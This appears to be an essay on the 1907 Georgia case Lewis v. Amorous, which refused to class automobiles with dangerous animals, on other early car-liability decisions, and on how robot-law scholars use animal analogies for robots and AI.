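# Lewis v. Amorous (1907) and the comparison of cars, robots and AI with dangerous animals

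## What did the Georgia court decide in Lewis v. Amorous?

*Lewis v. Amorous* (1907) is a Georgia Court of Appeals decision about who must pay when a car kills someone while its owner is not driving. After a car killed her son on an Atlanta street, Mrs. Lewis sued its owner and the two men who ran the garage where the owner kept it. Her lawyer argued that the law should class automobiles with ferocious animals, whose keepers can owe damages for what the animals do. The court refused because the judges thought the danger came from drivers rather than cars. Scholars of robot law have since discussed the case because they face a similar choice about machines that act with nobody at the controls.

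### The rules on negligence and on animals

Most claims for accidental injury are based on negligence, under which people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The same court had applied this rule to an automobile nine months earlier, in *Murphy v. Meacham* (1907). The noise and horn of George Murphy's car frightened a mule, and an eleven-year-old child was injured. The jury awarded $500 because the car had been run negligently, and the court upheld the verdict. The judges added that if the car had been running properly, Murphy would not have had to pay merely because it frightened the mule.

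Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even if the defendant took all reasonable care. For example, a farmer whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and trample the crop must pay for the damage, however good his fence was. That rule appears in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of US injury law, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* excerpts. The Restatement has separate rules for wild animals and for bad-tempered domestic animals.

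Under the wild-animal rule, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is strictly liable for harm that comes from its dangerous nature. The plainest Georgia example is a later Court of Appeals case, *Candler v. Smith* (1935). A baboon escaped from Asa G. Candler Jr.'s private zoo and got into a neighbour's parked car. It advanced on her, and she tripped over her doormat as she ran for the house. She won $10,000 without having to prove that Candler had been careless or knew that this particular baboon was dangerous. The judges said the law presumed negligence, but they required a degree of care that would "absolutely prevent" such an injury, which in effect made Candler strictly liable. They relied on much older authority, including a case recorded by Lord Hale in which a monkey broke its chain and bit a child.

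Under the known-vice rule, the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the particular animal was dangerous. Lawyers call this the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". In *Harvey v. Buchanan* (1904), a mule got into a pasture and killed a young goat worth one dollar. The goat's owner won a judgment for the dollar and $26.05 in costs, but the Supreme Court of Georgia reversed it because nothing in the record showed that the mule's owner knew she was vicious.

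Georgia also had a statute on dangerous animals, which dates to the state's code of 1863, according to Justia's history of the provision. In 1907 it was section 3821 of the Civil Code. Anyone who kept "a vicious or dangerous animal of any kind" owed damages if he managed it carelessly or let it loose, and it injured a person who was not at fault. The statute did not distinguish between baboons and mules, but judges did, by varying what the injured person had to prove about the keeper's knowledge.

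It was unsettled whether section 3821 made owners of animals known to be vicious strictly liable, or required negligence as well as knowledge. In *Friedman v. Goodman* (1905), decided by the Supreme Court of Georgia, a Savannah man knew that his dog had attacked a member of a neighbouring family, so he took it to the country and left it there. A farm hand turned it loose to catch a sheep, and the dog ran back to the city the same day and bit a woman of that family. She won $400. The justices thought the statute's language seemed to require carelessness in keeping an animal known to be vicious, not just keeping one. They declined to decide the point because this owner had plainly let the dog run loose.

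### The death of Branch Lewis Jr. and the four counts

The opinion's account of the accident comes almost entirely from Mrs. Lewis's petition. At about seven in the evening on 25 September 1905, children were skating and playing on Washington Street in Atlanta. Branch Lewis Jr. had been watching from the sidewalk and had started to cross when a car came down the street at "a dangerous and reckless rate of speed" and killed him. The driver, Percy Pybus, was nineteen and had no licence, so he was breaking a city ordinance by driving. Mrs. Lewis alleged that he had the children in plain view for a great distance and did not sound his horn after he passed Rawson Street.

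The car belonged to Martin F. Amorous, who kept it on North Pryor Street at a business where Edward H. Inman and John F. Toole sold, rented and repaired automobiles. Amorous's young son Clinton had the use of it and, according to the petition, turned it over to Pybus. Mrs. Lewis sued Amorous, Inman and Toole. She did not sue Pybus, although the judges remarked that he would of course have been liable if the allegations were true. The judges did not say why she left him out, but perhaps, at nineteen, he had little money to pay damages.

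Her petition had four counts, or alternative versions of the claim. Two relied on agency, the rule that an employer or other principal is liable for the negligence of someone acting on his behalf. In one, she alleged that the three men made Pybus their agent simply by permitting him to take the car. In the other, she alleged that they made Clinton their agent and that Clinton in turn appointed Pybus. The court rejected both. A principal is liable only for acts within the scope of the agent's task, and lending somebody a car gives him no task. Judge Powell, who wrote the opinion, called the step from permission to agency "a plain case of legal non sequitur". He cited decisions elsewhere that had cleared owners even when a paid chauffeur took the car out for his own purposes. A British act of 1903 sometimes made a person responsible for permitting the unlawful use of a motor car, but Georgia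 had no such statute.

These counts failed because the plaintiff explained how Pybus had supposedly become the defendants' agent, and that explanation showed he was not one. Judge Powell noted that the claim would have survived this stage if the plaintiff had merely alleged that the defendants had done the wrong "by their agent Pybus."

The other two counts concerned the defendants' own carelessness. Mrs. Lewis alleged that the car was large, heavy, fast and complicated, and unsafe in the hands of anyone without the age and experience to manage it. She said the defendants had nevertheless kept it in a way that gave an inexperienced youth the opportunity to drive it around Atlanta. In one of these counts, she also alleged that the car's city licence was in Clinton's name, so letting anyone else drive it was negligent.

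The comparison with dangerous animals came up in argument, in support of the two negligence counts, neither of which mentions animals. The dog's owner in *Friedman* had to pay even though he had not set the dog on anyone or untied it himself. If a car is treated like that dog, handing it to Pybus resembles allowing a dangerous animal to go at liberty. The owner and the garage men would then owe damages though none of them was driving, and Mrs. Lewis would not have to show that Pybus was working for them.

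The defendants demurred, meaning they objected that the pleaded facts, even if all true, gave the plaintiff no claim. The city court of Atlanta, which OpenJurist's *3 Ga. App* lists as the court below, sustained the objection and dismissed the action, and the Court of Appeals affirmed. Because the courts took the pleaded facts as true, better proof of them could not have helped Mrs. Lewis. The case ended without witnesses or a jury, so the judges heard no evidence on how dangerous a car was in 1905 or how easily a beginner lost control of one.

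The judges drew on their own experience instead. Judge Powell joked that, given what Georgia paid its judges, few if any of them had ever owned an automobile. Some had occasionally ridden in one, though, and had found that at times it showed "such an indisposition to go" that human ingenuity could hardly get it moving. The joke has some force as an argument, because an animal is dangerous in that it may move when nobody wants it to, and these cars often wouldn't move at all. But a stalled car is poor evidence about a car at speed, and Powell wrote later in the opinion, "In running, automobiles are dangerous machines."

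### The two reasons for the decision

The court dealt with the animal comparison briefly. "It is not the ferocity of automobiles that is to be feared," Judge Powell wrote, "but the ferocity of those who drive them. Until human agency intervenes ..." A dog or a bull can leave its pen and attack somebody on its own, whereas a car needs someone to start and steer it.

The other reason concerned proximate cause, which means a cause close enough to the harm for the law to attach liability to it. The judge said the claim would fail even if it were negligent to leave a car in a garage without chaining it down or locking it in, an idea he thought contrary to all common sense. The injury came directly from the negligence of Pybus, "a conscious, efficient, and responsible actor" for whose conduct the defendants were not liable. Lawyers call someone like Pybus an intervening actor, a responsible person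 whose own act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

Most of the result rests on Pybus. Take every mention of dogs and bulls out of the case, and Mrs. Lewis still had an ordinary allegation that three men had carelessly let a beginner get at a heavy, fast machine. The animal passage does not answer that allegation. The passage on proximate cause does, and it could have disposed of both negligence counts had nobody mentioned animals. The two reasons also share a premise, since each depends on a responsible human being standing between the garage and the child. (Whether they survive when no such person is there is a separate question.)

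Other decisions of the same court support this. In *Murphy*, a frightened mule came between the car and the child's injury. The defence wanted the jury told that the "intervening act of the animal" made the damage too remote. The trial judge refused, and the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld him, saying it would be "ridiculous" on the evidence to call anything but the automobile the proximate cause. In *Phillips v. Cleveland* (1923), an owner left his team unhitched and unattended in a town street, and it ran away and injured another man's mule. He was liable for ordinary negligence, whatever the temper of his animals. A team left standing can bolt by itself, so leaving it was careless in a way that, to the judges of 1907, leaving a car in a garage was not.

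Mrs. Lewis's lawyer had tried to hold Amorous liable despite Pybus's role by invoking the doctrine of attractive nuisance, under which an owner may be liable for leaving out something that draws children into danger. The standard cases involved children playing on railway turntables. Judge Powell was willing to suppose that a car might count as such a thing. But Pybus was not a child, and the petition did not allege that he was so lacking in sense that the car would lure him and he would not know better than to meddle with it. The judge cited a New York decision that had cleared an owner after two small boys set his parked car in motion, but he declined to approve it so far as it treated small boys like responsible adults. The Georgia court might therefore have decided differently if an eight-year-old had started Amorous's car.

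The court's causal reasoning has a weakness. Mrs. Lewis alleged that "to permit such a machine to be run by him was negligence", which is a complaint about entrusting the car to a beginner. The court answered as if the defendants had merely left the car where he could take it. The petition partly supported that reading, because it also included references to the way the defendants "kept" the car and to an "opportunity" to use it. But these are different kinds of carelessness, and the court never separated them. When someone hands a fast car to a person who cannot drive it, bad driving is exactly the risk that made handing it over careless, so it seems odd for that driving to relieve whoever handed it over of responsibility.

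Judge Powell closed by noting that Georgia had not yet passed the motoring regulations that many other states had, and that until it did, courts would decide motoring cases under the common law. He added that the judges had learned, outside the record, that a criminal court had convicted Pybus of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced him for killing the boy. He wrote that the people immediately responsible would be held fully liable, but not persons "so remotely connected with the injury" as these defendants.

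### Bad dogs, vicious bulls and evil-disposed mules

The judge wrote that automobiles did not belong in a class with "bad dogs, vicious bulls, evil-disposed mules, and the like". These are domestic animals rather than wild ones, and they are dangerous because of a bad temper that most of their kind do not share. As a law student in 1936, Richard M. Nixon, the future US president, wrote in *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation* of counsel who wanted motorists to bear the absolute liability of the "keeper of vicious dogs or evilly-disposed mules". He cited *Lewis* as "a typical decision" refusing to impose it.

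The wild-animal rule depends on the kind of animal. Candler was liable because baboons are dangerous, regardless of how his own baboon had behaved before. The known-vice rule depends on the individual animal and what its keeper knew about it, which is why Maud's owner was not liable. Read literally, then, the court refused to treat a car's owner like a man who knows that his dog bites. It did not mention lions or bears. But a judge who would not compare a car to a dog known to bite was very unlikely to compare it to a lion, so we can infer that the court rejected the wild-animal rule for cars too.

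The court's examples also fit Mrs. Lewis's case rather badly. She alleged no defect in Amorous's car and no history of accidents. She argued that cars as a category were dangerous in inexperienced hands, which is closer to the wild-animal rule, but the court replied with examples of individual animals with known vices. The opinion therefore does not settle what duty an owner would have if he knew that his own car tended to slip its brake and roll into the street. The court's remark that cars are "usually" harmless until human agency intervenes leaves room for such a car.

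Nixon's phrase "absolute liability" is also a little stronger than the Georgia law of the time supports. Judge Powell, who refused to apply the law on keepers of ferocious animals, did not use the phrase. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court of Georgia had left open whether the keeper of a dog he knew to be vicious was liable even if he had not been careless.

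## How did other courts classify the automobile, and did the answer last?

In the first decade of the twentieth century, several American courts agreed with the Georgia judges that a car is not dangerous per se, meaning dangerous in itself however carefully someone uses it. They compared cars with carriages, locomotives and explosives, but hardly ever mentioned dangerous animals. Many of their cases concerned cars that had frightened horses. The classification has mostly survived, but owners lost some of the protection it gave them because courts and legislatures later found other ways to make them pay for accidents that borrowers caused.

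### The "devil wagon"

When these judges were writing, many people loathed cars, which newspapers called "devil wagons". *Devil Wagons*, a collection of clippings from Allen County, Indiana, includes a Fort Wayne News report of 27 August 1902 that the "devil wagon" had "claimed two more victims yesterday". The writer found it strange that people who would think a man insane for whipping his horses through the streets at a gallop saw nothing odd in driving a car at forty miles an hour. Mobs in New York City attacked cars at least thirteen times in 1904, according to Pearl's *Hands Off the Wheel* (2020), and farmers near Rochester, Minnesota, ploughed up roads so that horses could pass but cars could not. Class resentment probably played a part, since most early buyers were well-off businessmen, doctors and engineers.

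None of the judges in the cases below used the phrase "devil wagon", so it is a label for the period and not a legal doctrine. The closest they came was "monster machine", which the Indiana Supreme Court took from a plaintiff's complaint. In one of the clippings, headlined "Wants Devil Wagon", the Fort Wayne News reported on 17 September 1902 that the authorities were looking for a Mr. McIntyre of Auburn, whose heavy four-seated car had frightened a team of horses and left their driver badly bruised. Six weeks later a motorist called McIntyre, very probably the same man, set out from Auburn and frightened the horses of a funeral party. He became the defendant in one of the leading cases.

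### Frightened horses

The earliest case arose from an accident in Rochester, New York, on 18 October 1898. A laundry horse was standing in a narrow street, tied to a thirty-pound weight, when Jonathan West drove up in a steam carriage he had built himself. The horse bolted and damaged its wagon and harness. The city's Municipal Court awarded the horse's owners $17.45 for the damage, plus $25 because the fright had supposedly made the horse more nervous and so less valuable.

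West appealed, and in *Nason v. West* (1900) a New York county court judge held that someone who drives a strange new machine does not have to pay when it frightens a horse, unless the machine was unfit for the street or the driver was careless. The horse, he wrote, had no "paramount or exclusive right to the road". He also doubted the $25, because this horse had run away twice before and nobody could tell what another scare had done to its "permanent psychic equipment".

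Eleven months after West won, the New York Appellate Division restored the award in *Mason v. West* (1901), which is the same dispute with the plaintiffs' name spelled differently. The court ruled on the narrow ground that, under the rules of the time, a county judge could not reweigh disputed evidence. Witnesses had testified that people could hear the carriage two blocks away and that it passed the horse at ten or twelve miles an hour. The court added that it did not mean to call cars unlawful.

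In *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown* (1905), the Indiana Supreme Court held that using a car on a public road is not negligent in itself, but that a driver must allow for the car's noise, looks and novelty. Brown was driving a gentle horse down the narrow approach to a bridge at Attica when the company's men came towards him in a car at twenty miles an hour. The car was red, eight and a half feet high and, according to the complaint, the first of its kind in the community. Brown signalled to the men to stop until he could reach a side street, but they kept coming, and the horse ran away and threw him out of his buggy. The company argued that Brown had not shown negligence because he had not alleged that its driver knew what was frightening the horse. The court rejected this argument and upheld Brown's award.

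In *McIntyre v. Orner* (1906), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled for a woman who had been travelling behind the hearse that carried her son's body to a train. McIntyre overtook her carriage and frightened the horses, then met the funeral party again on his way home. Once past the hearse, he sped up and drove at the carriage at more than fifteen miles an hour. The horses whirled round, a wheel broke, and she fell out. McIntyre said he could not watch the horses because he had to watch the road for holes. The court held that this did not excuse speeding towards horses he already knew were nervous. But it also wrote that there was "nothing dangerous" in the use of a car by "an intelligent and prudent driver", a sentence motorists liked to quote.

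In all three disputes the motorist had to pay under ordinary negligence law. The favorable remarks about cars in the two Indiana opinions were therefore dicta, comments that were unnecessary to the result and that later courts may ignore. Animals appear throughout these opinions, but only as creatures that cars frightened, and no judge asked whether the car itself was like a dangerous animal.

### Borrowed cars

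Two other cases are closer to *Lewis*, because in each the injured man sued an owner who was not in the car. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Jones v. Hoge* (1907), a chauffeur took his employer's car from a public garage without permission, drove off on an errand of his own and ran over Jones. The court had to decide whether a car is so dangerous that its owner is liable whenever he has made it possible for a chauffeur to take it out. The trial judge first ruled for the owner, then ordered a new trial because there was evidence that the chauffeur was a poor driver. The Supreme Court reversed that order. It did not think a car belonged in the same category as "locomotives, gunpowder, dynamite", and it did not mention dangerous animals.

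The only figures it offered on the danger of cars came from a legal handbook published the year before. Of 3,482 deaths reported to the Chicago coroner in 1905, cars had caused five. For every person killed by a car, railroads had killed more than seventy and wagons had killed twelve. But these are raw totals, and Chicago had far fewer cars than wagons. They don't show how dangerous a car was per mile driven, which is closer to what the court needed to know.

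In *Cunningham v. Castle* (1908), the owner had given permission. Late one night in September 1904, Castle let his chauffeur, Harry Boes, borrow the Mercedes for a trip to Harlem, telling him to hurry back. Boes picked up a friend and two women, and at about 1:30 a.m. he hit Cunningham beside Central Park. The trial judge told the jury that Castle's consent made him as liable as if Boes had been driving on Castle's business, and the jury found for Cunningham.

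The Appellate Division reversed by three votes to two. Justice Clarke wrote for the majority that a car was an ordinary vehicle, no more dangerous in itself than a horse-drawn carriage, a gun or a sailing boat. He asked whether a master would have to pay if his gamekeeper borrowed the master's gun for his own hunting trip and carelessly shot someone. Clarke conceded that it might be wise to make owners responsible no matter who was driving, "but the law does not so provide."

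Justice Houghton dissented. He thought Boes had never quite stopped working for Castle, because Boes still had to put the car away for the night. Houghton also compared the car to a locomotive, which is a better comparison than the gun. If a railroad official lent an engineer a locomotive for a hurried trip, he wrote, one could hardly say that the engineer alone should be liable to the people he injured.

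### Courts that did call cars dangerous

Other judges used much harsher language. Xenophon Huddy, a New York lawyer, collected some of it in *The Law of Automobiles* (1909) in order to explain it away. The Washington judges had relied on the first edition of this handbook.

In *Christy v. Elliott* (1905), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a fifteen-mile-an-hour limit on country roads and a duty to stop for frightened horses. It reasoned that a car's odd shape, speed and puffing made it "a source of danger" to people in horse-drawn vehicles. In *Ex parte Berry* (1905), the Supreme Court of California upheld an ordinance that banned night driving on country roads, where the court considered cars "highly dangerous". Huddy printed that passage but told his readers that he did not vouch for it. The highest court of Massachusetts said in *Commonwealth v. Boyd* that cars needed regulation because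 people were apt to drive them too fast, and in *Commonwealth v. Kingsbury* it let the authorities ban cars from particular roads. An Ohio court upheld a $25 fine on a motorist who had broken a seven-mile-an-hour limit that did not apply to streetcars. It reasoned that pedestrians can avoid a streetcar more easily because it stays on its rails.

These rulings conflict with *Lewis* less than their wording suggests. The judges were deciding what a legislature or a city could forbid, not who should pay after an accident. A state that caps the speed of cars because people often drive them badly need not also make careful drivers pay for every injury.

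*Ingraham v. Stockamore*, decided by the New York Supreme Court (a trial court, despite its name), is a real conflict because it was about who had to pay. (A case database dates it to 1903, but the judge discussed *Cunningham*, so it cannot be earlier than 1908.) An employee who had borrowed Stockamore's car for a pleasure trip with friends hit a doctor's gig parked in Gloversville and injured the man sitting in it. Justice Spencer upheld a verdict against both Stockamore and the driver. He called it "absurd" to say that a car was no more dangerous than a team of horses, and pointed out that New York made owners register their cars and chauffeurs wear numbered badges, but had never required this for carriages. He concluded that an owner should be liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with his consent. Clarke had left such a change to the legislature, but Spencer thought that a court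 with no suitable rule had to make one.

Other judges wavered over how to classify the car. An opinion in another New York case, *Douglass v. Hewson*, described a powerful car as at least as dangerous to travellers as a train, because it was "confined to no particular track". In *Moore v. Roddie* (1919), the Washington Supreme Court had to correct its earlier statement that a car "is a dangerous instrumentality". The court explained that part of the opinion had been accidentally left out, and that it had meant a car driven carelessly.

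### How Lewis became a leading case

Huddy did much to make *Lewis* famous. In the preface to his second edition, he named the rule that cars are not dangerous per se as the most important development since the first edition, and quoted Judge Powell's passage on ferocity at length. He agreed with Powell's conclusion but objected to his joke about cars that would not start, saying the car had "already proven to be a practical vehicle". In the text he ranked *Lewis*, *Jones* and *Cunningham* as the leading decisions on the automobile.

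Huddy overstated the support from these cases. He wrote that all the "courts of highest resort" that had faced the question agreed, but of his three leading cases, only *Jones* came from a state's highest court. *Lewis* and *Cunningham* came from intermediate courts. His support from *Jones* is also partly circular. His second edition cites *Jones* in a footnote to the statement that cars are not to be classed with railroads, but the Washington judges had copied that sentence from his first edition. His lists also differ from Clarke's. Huddy wrote that a car does not belong with firearms, which he considered dangerous per se, while Clarke had cited a gun as an example of something that is not dangerous per se.

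Huddy said that the rule was of "the greatest importance" to motorists and the industry because it limited the laws that a state could constitutionally pass against cars. If a car were dangerous in itself, a legislature could presumably restrict it as tightly as explosives. But the Massachusetts court had just allowed a complete ban on some roads, so the limit was weaker than he suggested. He was also hardly neutral. He thanked a motoring magazine, the *Horseless Age*, for its help, and said that "gentlemen prominently interested in automobiling" had encouraged him to write the book.

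In *Dangerous Instrumentality* (2004), the anthropologist S. Lochlann Jain argues that once courts had decided a car was an ordinary object, they had to blame accidents on bad driving, and an injured pedestrian could usually collect only from the driver, who often had no money. Jain quotes a judge who dissented in 1931 from a ruling that protected the owner of a borrowed car. The judge called it "common knowledge" that such drivers were often "financially irresponsible". Courts could have compared cars to steamships and railways, whose operators already faced heavier duties, but they chose carriages and bicycles.

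Jain also argues that the rule removed a reason to design cars that did less damage to the people they hit. Inventors were already working on this. A 1909 patent shows a fender with a scoop that dropped automatically if the main fender failed to pick up whoever was in the way. The argument about money seems to me<br>

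## What have robot-law scholars drawn from the early car cases and the animal comparison?

Legal scholars have made little use of the early history of the car. Pearl wrote in 2019 that nobody in the field had explored the move from horses to automobiles "at any length", although Kyle Graham had drawn some general lessons from the early car cases in 2012. Ryan Calo, Deborah Johnson, Mario Verdicchio and John Danaher have all asked whether the law of animals suits robots, but they argue from dogs and horses rather than from what judges once said about cars.

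### Early cases and early analogies

Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, examined how courts first applied injury law to automobiles, aeroplanes, radio and television, and Tasers. He treated the early car cases as a group, and his abstract does not single out *Lewis* or any other decision. He found that the first lawsuits about an invention may differ from later ones, yet the rules they produce last surprisingly long. He also found that judges may decide those first lawsuits using analogies based on similarities of form, which "do not wear well over time".

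The frightened-horse cases from Rochester, Attica and Auburn are examples of untypical early cases. Much of the danger came from the car's noise and strangeness, so the judges had to decide how much allowance a motorist should make for a horse that had never seen a car. That question mattered less as horses got used to cars and then left the roads. The rule that a car is not dangerous per se lasted longer, although owners later lost some of the protection it gave them. *Lewis* was untypical in a different way, because its judges had hardly ever ridden in a car.

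The comparison of early cars to carriages is the obvious example of an analogy based on form. Judges grouped the two together because cars looked like carriages without the horse and used the same roads. The resemblance was little help in understanding what a heavy machine does to a pedestrian at forty miles an hour. In his dissent in *Cunningham*, Justice Houghton compared the car to a locomotive, which looked less like a Mercedes than a carriage did but was a better guide to the harm the car could do.

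The comparison with ferocious animals fits Graham's description less well, because Mrs. Lewis's lawyer based it on what a car could do to people, not on how it looked. Judge Powell also argued from what cars do, replying that a car does nothing until somebody drives it. His reply depends on how cars worked in 1907, so it is open to challenge once cars work differently.

With robots, judges could easily make the mistake Graham describes, because some companies build them in the shape of dogs. A court can learn almost nothing about a robot's risk from its shape. A six-wheeled delivery robot may have more in common with a stray dog, in the ways that matter, than a four-legged toy does, because it moves about in public by itself and its owner cannot predict every turn it takes. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* more usefully compares driverless cars to horses, on the ground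 that both can perceive and interpret the world around them. A driverless car does some of the work of the horse as well as that of the carriage, to which judges compared cars in 1900.

Graham's other three points concern the claims people bring, or fail to bring. He thinks it can be hard to separate an invention's unreasonable risks from the benefits people see in it. With cars, speed was both the attraction and the danger. He also thinks early users of a technology may have more trouble identifying and winning claims than people hurt after it is widely adopted. The early car cases are at least consistent with this, since everyone who recovered damages over a frightened horse had been outside the car. Finally, he suggests that injured people and their lawyers may be so unsure of winning that they bring few claims for a long time. Cars fit this point least well, since the owners of the Rochester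 laundry horse sued over an accident in 1898, when very few Americans had ever seen a car.

Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that locomotives and other machines of the Industrial Revolution injured people much more severely than anything before them, and that this led courts to replace an older strict liability with negligence. If he is right, the negligence rules that judges applied to cars had developed in response to earlier machines.

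### The second bite and emergent behaviour

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, asks whether the law could hold an owner responsible the second time his robot hurts someone, as it does the second time his dog bites. This would apply the known-vice rule to a machine. He also asks whether courts could sort robots, as they sort animals, by whether they may roam. The owner of a straying horse or sheep can be strictly liable for the intrusion, but people customarily let dogs and cats wander without liability. The legal result of comparing a robot to an animal therefore depends on which animal is chosen.

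Calo does not propose either rule. He calls the questions "fascinating and important" and says that scholars should now make "deep dives" into single analogies such as this one. He also notes that Sam Lehman-Wilzig had already included dangerous animals in a 1981 list of possible legal models for artificial beings, along with products, slaves, children, agents and others.

Calo is more interested in emergent behaviour, his term for useful machine behaviour that its makers did not specify or foresee. People give a system a goal and train it to reach it, instead of writing code for every movement, and the system may find a solution nobody would have thought of. For example, Gillette reportedly fed design requirements into a program called the "Creativity Machine", which produced a patentable improvement to a toothbrush. Calo avoids the word "autonomy" because it suggests that the robot decides,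 and he sees nothing like intent in the robots of his day.

Emergent behaviour makes negligence harder to prove because a plaintiff must show proximate cause as well as carelessness, and proximate cause largely depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the injury. Calo imagines a man who buys a robot and tells it to deliver a package. The robot does so in a way nobody expected and badly injures a passer-by. The owner can say he had no reason to expect this, and the manufacturer can say much the same, since it designed the robot to find its own methods. The passer-by then has nobody to blame for the injury. Strict liability would not entirely solve the problem because, as Calo points out, it also requires foreseeability.

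In *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo, Balkin (2015) argues that any new technology will foreseeably injure someone eventually. But the owner, the retailer, the hardware designer and the programmers may each be unable to foresee how or when. Whether an injury counts as foreseeable therefore depends largely on how specifically a court describes the harm.

The best reason to look at animals is probably that the known-vice and wild-animal rules both depend on a known kind of danger and do not require the keeper to foresee the details. The keeper of a dog that bites can be liable under the known-vice rule even though he cannot foresee whom it will bite next or when. Under the wild-animal rule, Asa Candler did not have to foresee how his baboon would hurt somebody.

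However, the second-bite rule works only if the later danger is of the same kind as the first. A dog that has bitten once may well bite again, but a robot that learns might knock over a cyclist and later shut a child's hand in a gate. Its owner would have learned very little about the second risk from the first accident. The rule also doesn't help the cyclist, who was hurt before anyone had notice.

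Calo suggests that courts may have to rely less on foreseeability and more on keeping risk at a tolerable level, as environmental and financial regulators do. He thinks this especially likely where several systems interact. In one of his examples, pricing programs reacted to one another until a book was on sale for millions of dollars. Balkin mentions liability without fault as the traditional solution but warns that it may stifle innovation in a young field.

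Another of Calo's examples is close to the facts of *Lewis*. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a court may presume that the warehouse owner was careless, provided the owner had exclusive control of the barrel. If a man jumps out, the court asks instead whether he was doing his job. Neither approach fits a robot that jumps, since control over it may be spread among its owner, its manufacturer and several programmers. Judge Powell had an easier task because the car stayed where people left it and Pybus was a man, so the court could ask whether he was anybody's agent.

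Balkin also objects to Calo's method of identifying a technology's "essential qualities" and then asking how the law should respond. He thinks those qualities depend on how people use the technology, which keeps changing. In 1991 anonymity might have seemed essential to the internet, but by 1999 it was clear that people had overstated its importance. Judge Powell's joke about cars that would not start became outdated even more quickly.

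### Whether the metaphor decides the case

In a later article, *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo (2016) writes that the metaphors courts choose for a new technology can be "outcome determinative". His plainest example is email. The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, protects a sealed letter better than a postcard that anyone can read. The US Justice Department argued that an email was like a postcard, and some courts agreed and gave email less protection.

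Regulators make such choices too. The Federal Aviation Administration classed drones as aircraft, which severely limited their use for deliveries. Calo credits Sam Sudar, a computer science student, with observing that the agency would have had no jurisdiction if it had likened drones to carrier pigeons. The Food and Drug Administration compared surgical robots to laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery and so approved them faster. Accident reports since then indicate that the robots can go wrong in ways that keyhole surgery generally does not, as one would expect from Graham's point about analogies.

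Calo also cites a 2011 psychology experiment in which Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people a description of an imaginary city with rising crime. Some read that crime was a "wild beast preying on the city", and others that it was a "virus infecting the city". Of those who read about a beast, 74% recommended more law enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest preferred social reforms.

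That is a large difference for a figure of speech, but most people in both groups wanted more enforcement, so the metaphor changed only the size of the majority. The result is also disputed. Gerard Steen and colleagues reran the experiment for a 2014 paper and found no effect from the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which they found one. None of these experiments tested judges, who have precedents to follow and must give reasons.

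In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 sitting trial judges an accident to assess and varied whether a person or a computer had been driving. They did not test metaphors. The judges assigned more responsibility to the self-driving car for the same accident and awarded more compensation for the same injury. Rachlinski and Wistrich quote Graham's remark that the public "can exaggerate the harms associated with an innovation", and their results suggest that judges can too. They also mention a motoring rule they consider too demanding. Justice Holmes held in 1927 that drivers at a railway crossing had to stop and get out to look if they could not otherwise be sure that no train was near.

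*Lewis* shows that courts do not always act on suspicion of a new machine. But it is not a good example of a metaphor deciding a case, because the reasoning on proximate cause would have been enough to support the result without the animal comparison. The comparison made the opinion memorable. A reader who knew the case only from Huddy or Nixon could easily miss that Mrs. Lewis was complaining about people who let a beginner drive.

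Most of Calo's article is about judges who use the word "robot" to describe people. They say, for instance, that a judge must not apply the law like a robot, or that a person whom someone else controlled like a robot may escape punishment. In these opinions a robot is a machine that looks and acts like a person but has no discretion. Calo thinks this picture is increasingly out of date, because real robots can behave in ways nobody programmed. The picture closely resembles Judge Powell's view of the car, which was usually harmless until a person intervened. Judges who think of robots this way will look for the person in control and may be slow to notice that nobody is controlling the robot.

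### Animals instead of people

Kate Darling, who studies human-robot interaction at MIT, argues in *The New Breed* (2022; first published in 2021) that our long history with animals is a better guide to robots than the comparison with humans. She thinks we imagine robots as artificial humans and so expect them to take our jobs or turn on us. People have worked alongside animals and kept them as companions without thinking of them as substitute people.

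One of Darling's examples is Sophia, a robot with a realistic human appearance. Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship in October 2017, and reporters called Darling to ask whether robots deserved human rights. She considered the grant a publicity stunt for a machine "not nearly as advanced as people imagine". Here too, the robot's appearance had misled people. Neil Richards and William Smart, whom Calo cites, use the term "Android Fallacy" for the error of treating robots differently merely because they resemble people.

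Comparing robots to humans rather than animals also affects liability. If people think of a robot as a kind of person, they may be inclined to blame the robot, which has no money, and the company that sold it may avoid paying. Animal law assumes that the animal acted by itself and holds its keeper liable. In Pybus, by contrast, the court treated the driver as the responsible actor and held no one else liable.

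### The objection that people make robots

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio had already argued against the comparison in "Why robots should not be treated like animals" (2018). They criticized, among others, a proposal by Schaerer and colleagues (2009) to hold the owner of a semi-autonomous machine liable for supervising it negligently, as the law does with the owner of a domestic animal. Johnson and Verdicchio agreed that manufacturers and owners should not escape liability, but simply because robots are "manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability". An animal's owner can train it but did not design it, whereas a robot is designed entirely by people. According to Johnson and Verdicchio, its makers have complete knowledge of its circuits, and human coders wrote its instructions. Even a machine that learns depends on people to set it up and train it.

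John Danaher partly defended the analogy in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He thinks it helps rebut the claim that a manufacturer cannot be liable for a robot that acts by itself, because the law has long held people liable for what their animals do. He also doubts that the line between natural and artificial is so sharp, since breeders have shaped domestic animals over many generations and engineers work with inherited materials and techniques.

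Danaher also denies that anybody has complete knowledge of a robot, because large teams assemble robots from existing parts and some of the software is opaque even to experts. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for Johnson and Verdicchio. Calo's account of emergent behaviour supports this, since a team can write every line of a training program and still not know what the trained system will do.

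Danaher's further argument, that understanding how something works does not make a person responsible for what it does, is weaker. He says that scientists have mapped the genes and nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans*, and nobody thinks them responsible for its conduct. But those scientists did not make or sell the worm, while Johnson and Verdicchio were talking about people who make and sell robots.

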